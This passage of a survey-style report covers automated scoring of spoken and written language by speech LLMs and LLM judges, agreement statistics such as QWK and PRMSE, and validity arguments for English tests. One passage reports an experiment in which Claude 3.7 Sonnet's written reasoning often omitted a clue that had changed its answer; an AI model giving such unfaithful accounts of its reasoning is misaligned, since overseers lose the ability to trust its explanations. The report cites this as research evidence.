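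The same team then tuned Qwen2-Audio on half the recordings and tested it on the other half. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs* (2026) reports fluency correlations from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the method. The best version learned from all five human raters' individual marks, and so from how much they disagreed. Even after tuning, the models rarely or never gave the lowest scores or a 10.

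The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the tuned model also had a different prompt and an added component that outputs a number directly, whereas the untuned model had to write its scores as text. The 0.85 is also at the high end, as another tuned version reached 0.74 in *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025). *English Pronunciation Evaluation without Complex Joint Training* (2025) reports 0.733 for its tuned version and about 0.777 for the best specialised systems. Even so, tuning clearly makes a very large difference.

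Ma and colleagues found the same with Linguaskill, where tuning Qwen2-Audio on more than 31,000 tests raised the correlation between its overall scores and examiners' marks from 0.640 to 0.954. The untuned model probably did better here than on the Mandarin speakers' sentences because each Linguaskill score averages five parts of a test and the candidates range from beginners to advanced speakers. On the last part of the test, using all the untuned model's probabilities instead of only its top choice raised the correlation from 0.178 to 0.371.

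With that many marked tests, the older designs were nearly as good. An audio network reached 0.934 and a text network 0.942. On a smaller collection, with 6,640 tests for training, the tuned speech LLM beat the text network by more, 0.833 to 0.753. So a speech LLM may be most useful to organisations with few marked recordings.

Ma and colleagues also tuned a version only on candidates reading aloud, and it still reached 0.911 on the whole test. They take this as a sign that it can assess grammar and word choice. But people reading aloud don't choose their words, so this training can't have taught it much about either. It may have relied on delivery, since good delivery usually goes along with good grammar.

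A stronger general-purpose model is not necessarily a better grader of speech. *OpenEnded* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, without tuning, on 1,000 answers to open questions, again from Mandarin speakers. Gemini 2.5 is the stronger model in general, but it was not clearly better than 2.0 at grading. Specialised models trained only on people reading aloud graded accuracy and prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) better than Gemini, but fluency worse.

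The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 score nearly 9,000 more recordings and used those scores to train smaller, specialised models. The smaller models scored speech better than Gemini had. Gemini's random errors probably cancelled out in training, as examiners' errors can.

### Does a speech LLM use the sound?

A model that receives a recording may still base its answer mostly on the words. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) tested eight audio models on standard benchmarks with and without the audio. Without it, most kept over 60% of their original accuracy, because they could work out many answers from the text of the questions.

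Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested this on judges. They synthesized the same sentence in two tones of voice, such as angry and sad, and wrote a suitable reply to each. A judge received one recording and both replies, and had to choose the reply that fitted. Since the words were identical, the judge could use only the tone to decide.

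Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling it to pay attention to emotion raised this to 65%. But when it received both recordings together and had to match them to the replies, it was right 84% of the time, or 91% with the extra instruction. It could evidently detect the difference in tone but made little use of it when judging a single recording, which is how people would normally use such a judge.

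Text in the prompt can also override the sound. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave six audio judges recordings with a wrong label for the speaker's emotion. Five of the six identified the right emotion at most 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 47% to 10%. When the label gave the wrong language instead, Gemini still identified the spoken language every time. Judges seem to copy the text most on tasks they are already bad at, and scoring fluency may well be such a task for an untuned model.

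*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) looked inside audio models for signs of pain in a speaker's voice. The information was easiest to find in the early stages of processing and was largely lost before the model produced its answer. Training can help. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, trained a model on questions that text alone couldn't answer. After training, replacing the audio with silence hurt the model's performance much more than before. Tuning on examiners' marks may work partly for the same reason.

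### Confident comments without evidence

Speech LLMs can also explain their scores, which makes them attractive for teaching. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026), Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio to score whole sentences, words and individual sounds, and to write a comment justifying the scores. They checked whether the comments matched the model's scores and those of human raters.

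At the level of whole sentences, the comments had correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 with the model's own scores and 0.61 to 0.66 with the human ones. So the comments were good at justifying the model's scores, whether or not the scores were right. When a comment mentioned a particular sound, the correlation with human scores was just 0.07. (These figures are approximate, because another language model picked out what each comment referred to.)

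One comment reads, "The word TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter." A teacher would talk about the *r* sound or the vowel. Letters belong to spelling, and the prompt included the written sentence, so the model may have based its comment on the text instead of the recording. A learner couldn't tell, and might practise a sound she already says correctly.

The risk is greater still when a text LLM has only a transcript. If someone asks it about pronunciation, it can produce a score and a plausible remark about vowels with no evidence for either. Bannò and colleagues avoided this by not asking the model about pronunciation.

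The same problem can affect any LLM judge. Suppose a developer asks a judge whether a chatbot's summary of a medical study is accurate, but doesn't provide the study. The judge can still write a confident paragraph about accuracy, though it can only assess whether the summary sounds plausible. Asking it to explain its verdict won't reveal the problem, because the explanation can be just as confident.

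A better check is to ask whether a careful person could answer the question using only what the judge receives. If not, the developer needs to supply what is missing, here the study itself. The developer can then change one figure in the summary and run the judge again to see whether it compares the summary with the study.

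## How much agreement with human scores is enough?

Testing organisations mostly evaluate a scoring machine by comparing its scores with human scores for the same answers. They have to pick a statistic for the comparison and decide what value is good enough. Neither choice is easy, because the same machine can look excellent on one statistic and terrible on another.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an examiner gives five candidates scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. A strict machine scores each candidate one point lower, giving 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An erratic machine gives 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Its scores are one point higher than the examiner's for two candidates, one point lower for two others, and the same for one.

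Exact agreement is the share of candidates who get the same score from the machine and the examiner. It is 0% for the strict machine. Adjacent agreement is the share whose two scores are no more than one point apart. It is 100% for both machines.

The strict machine's scores still rise and fall exactly in step with the examiner's, so their correlation is 1. A teacher could safely use its scores to rank a class, but a university with a pass mark of 3 would wrongly reject the candidate who deserved exactly 3.

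Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, is the usual measure in research on essay scoring. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, explain, it corrects for chance agreement and gives large disagreements extra weight. It does this by squaring each difference:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

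The chance figure is the average squared difference when the machine's scores are paired with the examiner's at random. For the strict machine, the actual average squared difference is 1 and the chance figure is 5, so QWK is 0.80. For the erratic machine, the figures are 0.8 and 4, so QWK is also 0.80.

Root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of an error in points. It is the square root of the average squared difference between machine and human scores.

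Limits of agreement are a range that should contain about 95% of the differences between machine and examiner scores. They run from 1.96 standard deviations below the average difference to 1.96 above it. If the limits are −2 and +2, a candidate with a machine score of 3 could easily have got anything from 1 to 5 from the examiner.

| Measure | Strict machine | Erratic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
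| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average difference | −1 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | −1 to −1 | About −2 to +2 |

The two machines have the same QWK, but adding one point to every score makes the strict machine perfect, while no such adjustment will help the erratic one. The limits of agreement show this difference most clearly.

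QWK also depends on who takes the test. If the examiner's scores had been 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the strict machine had again given everyone one point less, its QWK would have been only 0.44. Its errors would be the same, but the candidates' scores would be closer together, so pairing the examiner's and machine's scores at random would produce smaller differences.

Adjacent agreement can make a machine look better than it is, as it did for the untuned speech LLM that gave nearly every reader a 7, 8 or 9.

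### Errors at the ends of the scale

These measures can give very different results for the same software. Xu and colleagues report a comparison of Linguaskill's software with examiners on 9,286 tests. The two agreed on the candidate's CEFR level in 56.8% of tests and were within one level of each other in 96.6%. A candidate would probably care more about the first figure, but it slightly understates how closely the software matches the examiners, because two nearly identical scores can fall on either side of a boundary between levels.

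The RMSE was 0.64 on the 0 to 6 scale, or about half a CEFR level. If the errors were balanced and roughly bell-shaped, the limits of agreement would be about 1.25 points, or about one level, either side of the examiner's score.

However, the software was too lenient with weak speakers and too harsh with strong ones. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing L2 English speaking using automated scoring technology*, found a similar problem when they compared an automatic marker with examiners on an online speaking test. They used the many-facet Rasch model and limits of agreement, which Cambridge English describes as new to language testing. The machine was very consistent, but its scores were slightly higher than the examiners' fair averages (their scores adjusted for each examiner's severity), particularly for weak speakers.

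One likely cause is that developers train these machines to minimize squared error, which favors scores near the average when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the scores that candidates deserve. For candidates who deserve two points less than average, the best predictions will be only about 1.3 points below average (0.8² × 2). These candidates gain about 0.7 of a point, and candidates who deserve two points more than average lose the same amount.

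If a machine is lenient with weak speakers and harsh with strong ones, its correlation with human scores would not reveal the problem, because the two sets of scores still rise and fall together. The average difference between them would not reveal it either, because the leniency and harshness cancel out. But a college that sets a low pass mark would admit too many people who can't follow its courses. Stretching the machine's scores back out would remove the pattern but make its random errors larger.

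### Why noisy human scores set a ceiling

So far the examiner has always been right. Real examiners make errors too, so even a perfect machine would not agree with them perfectly.

Testers deal with this by imagining a true score for each answer, which is the average score it would get from an unlimited number of raters. One rater's score is the true score plus some error. The rater's reliability is the share of the variation in their scores that comes from the true scores. Averaging several raters cancels out some of the error, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

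reliability of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, which Uehara estimated at 0.371 for people who rated English learners' fluency. The formula gives a reliability of 0.54 (0.742 ÷ 1.371) for two such raters and 0.979 for 80.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) works out how closely a machine that gave every answer its true score could match real human scores. Its highest possible correlation with the human scores is the square root of their reliability. The square root is needed because reliability is a share of variance, which is measured in squared points, whereas correlation is based on standard deviations, which are measured in points. The same ceiling applies approximately to QWK, as long as the machine's scores have the same average and spread as the human ones.

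| Number of raters averaged | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation a perfect machine can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.979 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.70 would therefore be nearly perfect against two of these raters, and far from perfect against all 80.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, demonstrated the problem with simulated scores for 10,000 answers. Because they had generated the true scores, they knew exactly how good each simulated machine was. One good machine had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true scores. Its correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 when the raters agreed poorly with each other and 0.86 when they agreed well. Uto's ceiling predicts both results. It is 0.76 for the poor pair and 0.94 for the good pair, and multiplying each by 0.91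 gives 0.69 and 0.86.

Researchers often treat the agreement between two human raters as the upper limit for a machine. Uto shows that this limit is too low. Both raters' errors reduce their agreement with each other, whereas a perfect machine adds no errors of its own. In one of Uto's simulations, two noisy raters had a QWK of 0.68 with each other, while a perfect scorer had 0.89 with their average. So a machine can agree with human raters more than they agree with one another, even if it is far from perfect.

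Uto also calculated a lower bar, for a machine that makes errors as large as one human rater's. It is the square root of the single rater's reliability multiplied by the reliability of the average. On one collection of essays by English learners, this bar averaged 0.58 and the ceiling 0.82. A specialised scoring model had reached 0.685, better than a single rater, though the comparison is rough because the model used a different split of the essays. On another collection, by American school students, a standard model reached 0.752, below the bar of 0.805, so the model with the lower QWK did better relative to human raters.

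The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, such as a dislike of one accent, an ideal scorer will agree with them less than the formula predicts. A machine that has learned the bias could agree with them more than the ideal scorer does.

### What "better than a human" means

Uehara applied Uto's method to speech. The study used recordings of 130 English learners from ten Asian language backgrounds, each in a role play with an interviewer about a part-time job. About 80 trained raters had scored every recording from 0 to 10 for fluency and nine other qualities. Few studies have nearly this many raters, and the average of their scores is reliable enough that noise hardly limits the results.

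The machine's score came mainly from five measurements: the share of silence, the average number of words between pauses, speech rate, the rate of long pauses, and the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript. Uehara weighted them equally and used earlier research to decide whether each should raise or lower the score, so the formula was not fitted to the human ratings. The machine's score had a correlation of 0.764 with the raters' average fluency score.

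Uehara then asked an LLM from DeepSeek to score fluency from a transcript with information about pauses. Adding the LLM's score raised the correlation by 0.054, to 0.818. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.017 to 0.108, so the gain was probably real but might be very small.

The measurements seem to have contributed most to the combined score's agreement with human scores. The LLM used only about six different scores, which left 27% of pairs of speakers tied, and the measurements separated them. How Uehara described the pauses to the LLM made no clear difference. The LLM's scores alone had a correlation of 0.774 with human scores when the prompt gave summary statistics and 0.705 when the transcript marked each pause, but 130 recordings were too few to tell whether this gap was due to chance. Adding the measurements raised the correlation from 0.687 to 0.815 even with the weakest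 version of the prompt.

To compare the machine with people, Uehara calculated how well each rater agreed with the average of the others. The combined score was closer to the consensus than 81% of the individual raters, though the best rater, at 0.88, did clearly better.

The paper reports that individual human raters' correlations with the consensus had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73. The mean is lower because some raters agreed with the consensus very poorly. By a rough calculation, the bottom half averaged about 0.44.

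Uehara uses the mean, 0.62, as the main threshold because it is close to the 0.60 that Uto's formula gives, and reports that the machine also beats the median, 0.73. The median seems the fairer comparison, since a testing organisation would retrain or remove many of the raters who pull the mean down. The five measurements alone beat the mean comfortably but the median by only 0.03.

Beating these raters is also less impressive than it sounds, because they disagreed so much. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged just 0.39. If their disagreements were random errors, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the machine was about as accurate as the average score from three or four of these raters.

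But the raters may also have defined fluency differently. Perhaps some rewarded speed and others rewarded speech that was easy to follow. The consensus would then be a compromise that few of them held, and a machine could match it better than most raters did without being a better judge of fluency by any rater's definition.

Uehara's results for the other nine qualities are a further reason for caution. A formula based on the five measurements had a correlation of 0.686 with the consensus on how logical a speaker was, while the average rater's correlation with the consensus was no higher than 0.62 for any quality. By this standard, the formula is better than a human at judging logic, even though it takes no account of what anyone said. It succeeds because people who spoke fluently also tended to get high ratings for everything else. When Uehara controlled for the raters' overall impression,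 the formula's correlation with fluency was still 0.44, but its correlation with logic fell to −0.17.

Better examiners would be much harder to beat. A single Linguaskill examiner has a reliability of about 0.90, which implies a correlation of about 0.95 with the true scores. The correlation for Uehara's machine is about 0.83, after correcting for the small amount of noise in the consensus. The comparison isn't exact, because Linguaskill's candidates ranged more widely in ability.

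Uehara's figures are also rank correlations, which compare only the order of the speakers, so they would be the same if the machine had scored everyone three points lower. Uehara works for Aflo Technologies, which runs the scorer and has not released its code, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Where testers set the minimum

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed minimum standards that testing organisations still widely use. Machine scores should have a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation of at least 0.70 with human scores. If machine scores agree with human scores less well than two people's scores agree with each other, the gap should be less than 0.10. The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

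The minimum is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the machine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. This is meant to exclude machines whose scores are mostly noise. The limit on the drop is for tests with very consistent examiners. If two examiners have a QWK of 0.90 with each other and the machine has 0.72, the machine meets the 0.70 minimum but is a poor replacement for either. The limit on the average difference excludes machines that are too strict or too lenient overall. The strict machine from the five-candidate example passes on QWK, at 0.80, but its average is 0.7 standard deviations too low.

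Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so a machine with a QWK of 0.70 would normally score alongside a person. The same figure is much weaker support for letting a machine score alone.

Noise in human scores also makes these standards unfair. A perfect machine would correlate at 0.61 with one of Uehara's raters and fail. Loukina and colleagues' good machine would fail with one pair of raters and pass with another. Their simulation shows that comparing a machine's agreement with the raters to the raters' agreement with each other doesn't solve the problem. This comparison sometimes ranked nearly perfect machines below mediocre ones tested against different raters.

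Researchers at ETS therefore prefer to estimate how well a machine predicts the true scores. Their measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (machine's average squared error in predicting true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A value of 1 means the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score. Nobody can observe true scores, but testers can estimate both parts of the formula if two people independently score a sample of the answers.

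Suppose the average squared difference between the two raters' scores is 0.6. Each rater contributes half of this, so one rater's error variance is 0.3. If the variance of human scores is 1, the variance of true scores is 0.7. If the machine's average squared difference from one rater is 0.4, the rater's error accounts for 0.3 of it and the machine's error for the other 0.1. The machine's PRMSE is then 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

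Unlike correlation, PRMSE counts consistent strictness as an error. If the examiner's five scores were the true scores, the strict machine would have a PRMSE of 0.50 and the erratic machine 0.60, though both have a QWK of 0.80.

| Measure | Common minimum | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation | 0.70 | Scores that are mostly noise | A machine much worse than very good examiners |
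| Drop from human agreement | Less than 0.10 | A machine clearly worse than a second examiner | A poor machine tested against poor examiners |
| Average difference | Less than 0.15 standard deviations | Overall strictness or leniency | Leniency to weak speakers that harshness to strong ones cancels out |
| PRMSE | 0.70, or 0.95 to replace a human score directly | Poor prediction of true scores | Biases that the examiners share |

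ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives the minimums for PRMSE. Testers can treat machine and human scores as nearly interchangeable when PRMSE is above 0.95. If it is below 0.70, agreement with human scores is very weak evidence that the machine measures what it should.

The lower figure is a familiar standard, because testers often want a human rater to have a reliability of at least 0.70. But ETS points out that equal accuracy doesn't make a machine as safe as a human rater. A person's errors usually have little to do with other facts about the candidate, while a machine's may follow a pattern.

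ETS leaves the decision to judgment when agreement is between 0.70 and 0.95. Testers should require a higher value if agreement with people is their main evidence for the scores, if the machine's score will directly replace a human one, or if a wrong score could do a lot of harm. They should also agree on the minimum before they see the results, so that nobody is tempted to choose one that the machine passes.

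Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, tested how much a low PRMSE would affect pupils' results. They used an English test for schoolchildren and had software score one short writing task, which it did extremely accurately, with a PRMSE of 0.986. They then added random errors to the software's scores until the PRMSE fell to 0.46.

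On the full 32-question test, 96.8% of pupils still got the same overall level, out of four, as they did with human scoring. On a 16-question version, only 90.0% did. With the software's original scores, the figures were 99.3% and 98.8%. So bad scoring on a single task could change the level of one pupil in ten on a short test, and several badly scored tasks could do the same on a longer one. Casabianca and colleagues suggest avoiding scores with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless other evidence supports them.

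PRMSE has problems of its own. Casabianca and colleagues mention a task where the machine had a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of just 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a QWK of 0.86 should guarantee a PRMSE above 0.70 if the machine's scores were about as spread out as the human ones. Perhaps they came from different samples of answers. Testers often have two human scores for only a small share of answers (568 of 11,532 pupils in this study), so a surprising PRMSE is worth checking before acting on it.

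Uehara's machine falls just short of ETS's standard. Its PRMSE could be at most about 0.68, the square of its corrected correlation, even if the average and spread of its scores were ideal. The raters it beat fall much further short, with a reliability of 0.371. A machine can therefore be better than most of the available raters and still not be good enough for a high-stakes test.

Developers of LLM judges can use the same methods. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports PRMSE alongside QWK for AI systems that grade schoolwork, because QWK treats human scores as error-free. Developers can't safely borrow a figure from someone else's study, because QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 65 studies of LLM essay scoring that Li and colleagues reviewed.

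How much agreement a developer needs depends on the judge's job. A judge that decides whether a single chatbot answer is safe to send needs very high agreement because, as on a test with one question, there are no other scores to cancel out an error. A judge that compares two chatbots over thousands of answers can make many more random errors and still pick the better one. But a consistent preference for one chatbot's style could make it pick the wrong one, because scoring more answers doesn't remove that preference.

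## What must be shown besides agreement?

Agreement with human examiners shows only that a machine can replace them as scorers. Someone must also show that the scores measure what their users think they measure. Suppose a machine agrees perfectly with the best speaking examiners, and a university uses its scores to decide who can follow a chemistry lecture. The scores may measure speaking very well, but the university needs evidence about listening.

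Testers do this with a validity argument, a chain of claims, each backed by evidence, that leads from a performance to the use of its score. The idea goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains that Messick and his successor Michael Kane asked whether the evidence justifies what people infer from a score. On this view, the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

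According to Burstein and LaFlair (2025), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, Kane held that anyone who uses a test score assumes at least three things: that the scoring is appropriate and unbiased, that the person would get about the same score on another version of the test, and that the score gives some indication of how the person performs outside the test. Carol Chapelle and her colleagues added three more assumptions in 2008, when they applied Kane's method to the TOEFL.

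### The chain from an answer to a decision

The table follows the candidate who talked about city life, with Chapelle's name for each step in brackets.

| Step | Claim | Evidence for it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks (domain definition) | The tasks call for the kind of English that students use | Experts compare the tasks with university life | Students mostly need skills that the test leaves out |
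| Performance to score (evaluation) | The score reflects how well she answered | Clear rubrics, trained raters, agreement between machine and people | The speech recogniser mishears her accent |
| Score to expected score (generalization) | She would score about the same with other questions and raters | Consistent results across tasks, raters and test versions | She happened to get her favourite topic |
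| Expected score to ability (explanation) | She scores well because she speaks English well | Scores relate to other measures of English as theory predicts | She scores well because she has a good memory |
| Ability to life outside the test (extrapolation) | She will cope in seminars | Scores predict grades or teachers' judgments | She talks well to a computer but not in a group |
| Decision and consequences (utilization) | Using the score leads to good decisions and good teaching | Universities understand the scores, and learners prepare in useful ways | Learners practise the test's tasks instead of conversation |

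Burstein and LaFlair, who work for Duolingo, another seller of English tests, point out that the argument fails if an early claim lacks support. If the machine got the candidate's words wrong, a study of how other people's scores relate to their grades won't make her score right.

ETS organises its research on the TOEFL around these six steps. For the step from performance to score, Manna and colleagues report a check on 1,521 spoken answers that two people each scored. The two people's scores correlated at 0.96, and the engine's scores correlated at 0.89 with their average. That is strong agreement, though weaker than between the two people. The answers included both repeated sentences and interview answers, which are probably harder to score, so agreement on the interview alone could be lower.

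For the step to an expected score, the manual gives the speaking section a reliability of 0.94 and a standard error of 0.22 of a band. A candidate whose true level is 4.0 would get between about 3.6 and 4.4 on 95% of tests, before rounding. But this estimate is based on how consistently people perform across the eleven tasks in one sitting, so it doesn't account for a candidate having a bad day. It also wouldn't reveal an engine that marked a candidate down for their accent on all eleven tasks.

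The remaining steps had much less support when the manual came out in October 2025. ETS had concentrated on the choice of tasks and the scoring, and it planned to study the other claims once the test was running. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can compare new scores with university grades before any candidates have enrolled. But universities have had to rely on the scores since January 2026.

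Evidence from outside the test is often the hardest to get. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, evaluated eight machines on more than 27,000 essays from a French certification exam. They followed the framework of Williamson and colleagues, which also includes checking whether machine scores relate to independent measures, such as the candidate's results in another part of the test. They had to omit this check because they had no such data.

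### What a score misses and what it should ignore

Many of the failures in the table have one of two causes. A score may miss part of the construct, which testers call construct underrepresentation, or it may be affected by something unrelated to the construct, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. A speaking test with only reading aloud would have both faults, because it would miss the ability to find your own words and would penalise a fluent speaker who reads badly.

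Linguaskill's speaking score does not directly test interaction. Candidates talk to a computer, so they never have to deal with someone who interrupts or misunderstands them. Xu and colleagues therefore say that nobody should treat the score as a direct measure of the ability to interact, though they add that how well someone speaks alone may predict, to some extent, how well they handle a conversation.

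In a trial with 3,601 learners from 23 countries, 65.3% said the tasks were similar to how they used English in the real world. This is some support for Cambridge's choice of tasks, but learners who haven't yet worked or studied in English can't easily know what they will need.

Cambridge also used factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates how many underlying abilities are needed to explain a pattern of scores. If people who do well on one part of a test do well on all the others, one ability may be enough. Researchers applied it to 3,250 Linguaskill tests marked only by examiners and found that a single ability explained the results well. This supports averaging the five parts into one score.

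However, reading aloud fitted the pattern less well than the four parts in which candidates choose their own words. The researchers took this as evidence that reading aloud differs somewhat from spontaneous speech, and warned against using such restricted tasks alone to measure communication.

Factor analysis can't identify what the single ability is. It could be speaking, but confidence in front of a microphone would also raise all five scores. So would a halo effect, if the same examiner marked every part.

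The first machine for scoring essays, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade from 1966, relied on the fourth root of the number of words, according to Burstein and LaFlair. This measure is 4 for an essay of 256 words and 5 for one of 625. It can agree quite well with teachers' scores because good writers tend to write more in the time allowed. But it measures length rather than quality, so a student could raise it by repeating a paragraph.

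People who evaluate LLM judges face the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues built simple models that used only the surface form of chatbots' answers, and tested them on five public collections of judgments. The models reproduced between 55% and 67% of the judgments, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. So a judge can match people more often than chance without assessing what the answers say.

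### Repeating sentences and answering a recording

The two speaking tasks in the 2026 TOEFL show how testers can disagree about what a score covers. In Listen and Repeat, candidates repeat seven increasingly long sentences from a scene, such as a guide introducing visitors to a zoo. The manual's example starts with a six-word sentence about wildlife and ends with a thirteen-word sentence about the visitors' centre.

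Manna and colleagues defend the task as part of a test deliberately designed to measure both the ability to communicate and a few basic skills that predict overall proficiency. They cite research in which how well people repeated sentences predicted both their general proficiency and their speaking ability. This is probably because thirteen words of an unfamiliar language are hard to remember as pure sound, while people who understand the sentence can rebuild it from its meaning and grammar. The task is also quick, and it gives useful information about beginners, who might say almost nothing in an interview.

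The Take an Interview task covers communication. The questions start with the candidate's own experience and move on to opinions about wider issues. Candidates get no preparation time and have up to 45 seconds for each answer.

But the interviewer is a recording. In the manual's example, the final question begins with "Good points", which a candidate would hear even if she had said nothing. She has to understand a question and answer it, but she never has to react to a reply.

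*Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026) criticises both tasks. Ren and Blackhurst wrote the report for IELTS, an English test that competes with the TOEFL for applicants, so they had an interest in finding faults. IELTS candidates talk to an examiner for 11 to 14 minutes, while the new TOEFL speaking section takes about eight.

They argue that Listen and Repeat depends mainly on attention, memory and accurate pronunciation, because candidates don't have to decide what to say or adapt it to a listener. They also object that the new test no longer has the three speaking tasks in which candidates had to use information from a lecture or a text, something students do all the time.

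The criticism of Listen and Repeat is more serious because repetition accounts for 35 of the 55 points. Each of the eleven answers earns up to 5 points, and seven of them are repetitions. Suppose one candidate repeats every sentence perfectly but gets only 2 for each of the four interview answers. Her total is 43. Another candidate communicates much better and gets 5 for each interview answer, but she gets 3 for each repetition, so her total is 41. If the research that ETS cites is right, few people will have such uneven results, but a university would want to know about those who do. By comparison, reading aloud earns a fifth of the marks in Linguaskill, a test from Cambridge, one of the organisations behind IELTS.

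Ren and Blackhurst also criticise ETS's published interview features for not including a check on relevance, although ETS lists similarity to the question among its features for scoring writing. But people score some of the spoken answers, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

The critique has weaknesses. Ren and Blackhurst compared published documents and task descriptions, not the results of people who had taken both tests. The standard framework they considered for analysing the mental steps in speaking did not distinguish between the three tests, because all three involved every step. They reasonably blame the framework for ignoring interaction, but this means their argument depends on judgment. They also criticise a reading-aloud task that the new TOEFL doesn't have.

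Their central point still stands, because a task can predict an ability without requiring anyone to use that ability. Children's shoe sizes predict how well they read, since older children have bigger feet, but nobody would use shoe size to test reading. Repeating sentences is much closer to speaking than shoe size is to reading, but neither side has yet supplied evidence that it is close enough. Such evidence could include how well candidates with high repetition scores and low interview scores later do in seminars.

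### Do a rater's reasons count as evidence?

ETS researchers compared the evidence needed for different kinds of scoring in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025). For examiners, testers can point to training and certification based on the rubric. For a feature engine, they can show which measurements correspond to which parts of the rubric. They have neither kind of evidence for an LLM that has only been given a prompt, so the researchers recommend documenting why testers chose that model and prompt, and collecting more evidence about its scores. Testers could also ask the LLM to explain its scores, as they could with any rater, and this is especially tempting when they have so little other evidence of what the scores measure.

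Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, argue that an LLM's own explanations can't fill this gap as well as an examiner's can. They work for Cambridge and write about written exams. They say examiners belong to a system that gives us grounds to trust them. Examiners train together, annotate the passages that earned credit, and answer to a supervisor who can question them. Researchers have also asked examiners to think aloud while marking. Morley and Walland call the result a "bedrock of trust".

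They say a language model may simply produce a believable explanation when someone asks for one. They cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Researchers gave the model the same questions with and without a clue, and looked at cases where the clue changed its answer. On one set of questions, the model's written reasoning mentioned using the clue in only 30% of those cases.

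This is good evidence against taking a model's explanation at face value. But the case for examiners is incomplete, because accountability encourages people to be honest about their reasons but doesn't guarantee that they know them. Davis found that better and worse raters of TOEFL answers mentioned particular language features about equally often. Morley and Walland themselves accept that two examiners can give the same mark for different reasons.

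Some of Morley and Walland's best evidence about examiners doesn't depend on the examiners' explanations. In one study they cite, researchers varied whether exam scripts had male or female names and handwriting, and found no bias in the marks for chemistry or English literature. Developers can test an LLM the same way, by changing something irrelevant and comparing the marks. This is easier with an LLM because they can start afresh each time, whereas an examiner may remember the first version of an answer. Morley and Walland give good reasons to trust a well-run examination system, but these are weaker reasons to trust any one examiner's account of a mark.

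Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared the two kinds of explanation in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*. Thirty American college students each wrote an email in Chinese, and seven language models scored each email from 0 to 6 and gave reasons. The researchers measured how similar each model's reasons were to those of one human rater, using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity should be close to 1 for texts with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

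Hua and colleagues conclude that the reasons were more alike when the model and the rater gave the same score, but their figures don't support this. For six of the seven models, the average similarity was higher when the scores differed by one point than when they matched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.62 for one-point differences and 0.57 for matching scores. These averages come from at most 19 emails each, and in one case from a single email, so the differences may be due to chance.

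The models that scored most like the rater did not give the reasons most similar to the rater's. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, but when the scores matched, the similarity between its reasons and the rater's was only 0.45. OpenAI's o1 had a lower kappa, 0.66, but a higher similarity, 0.60.

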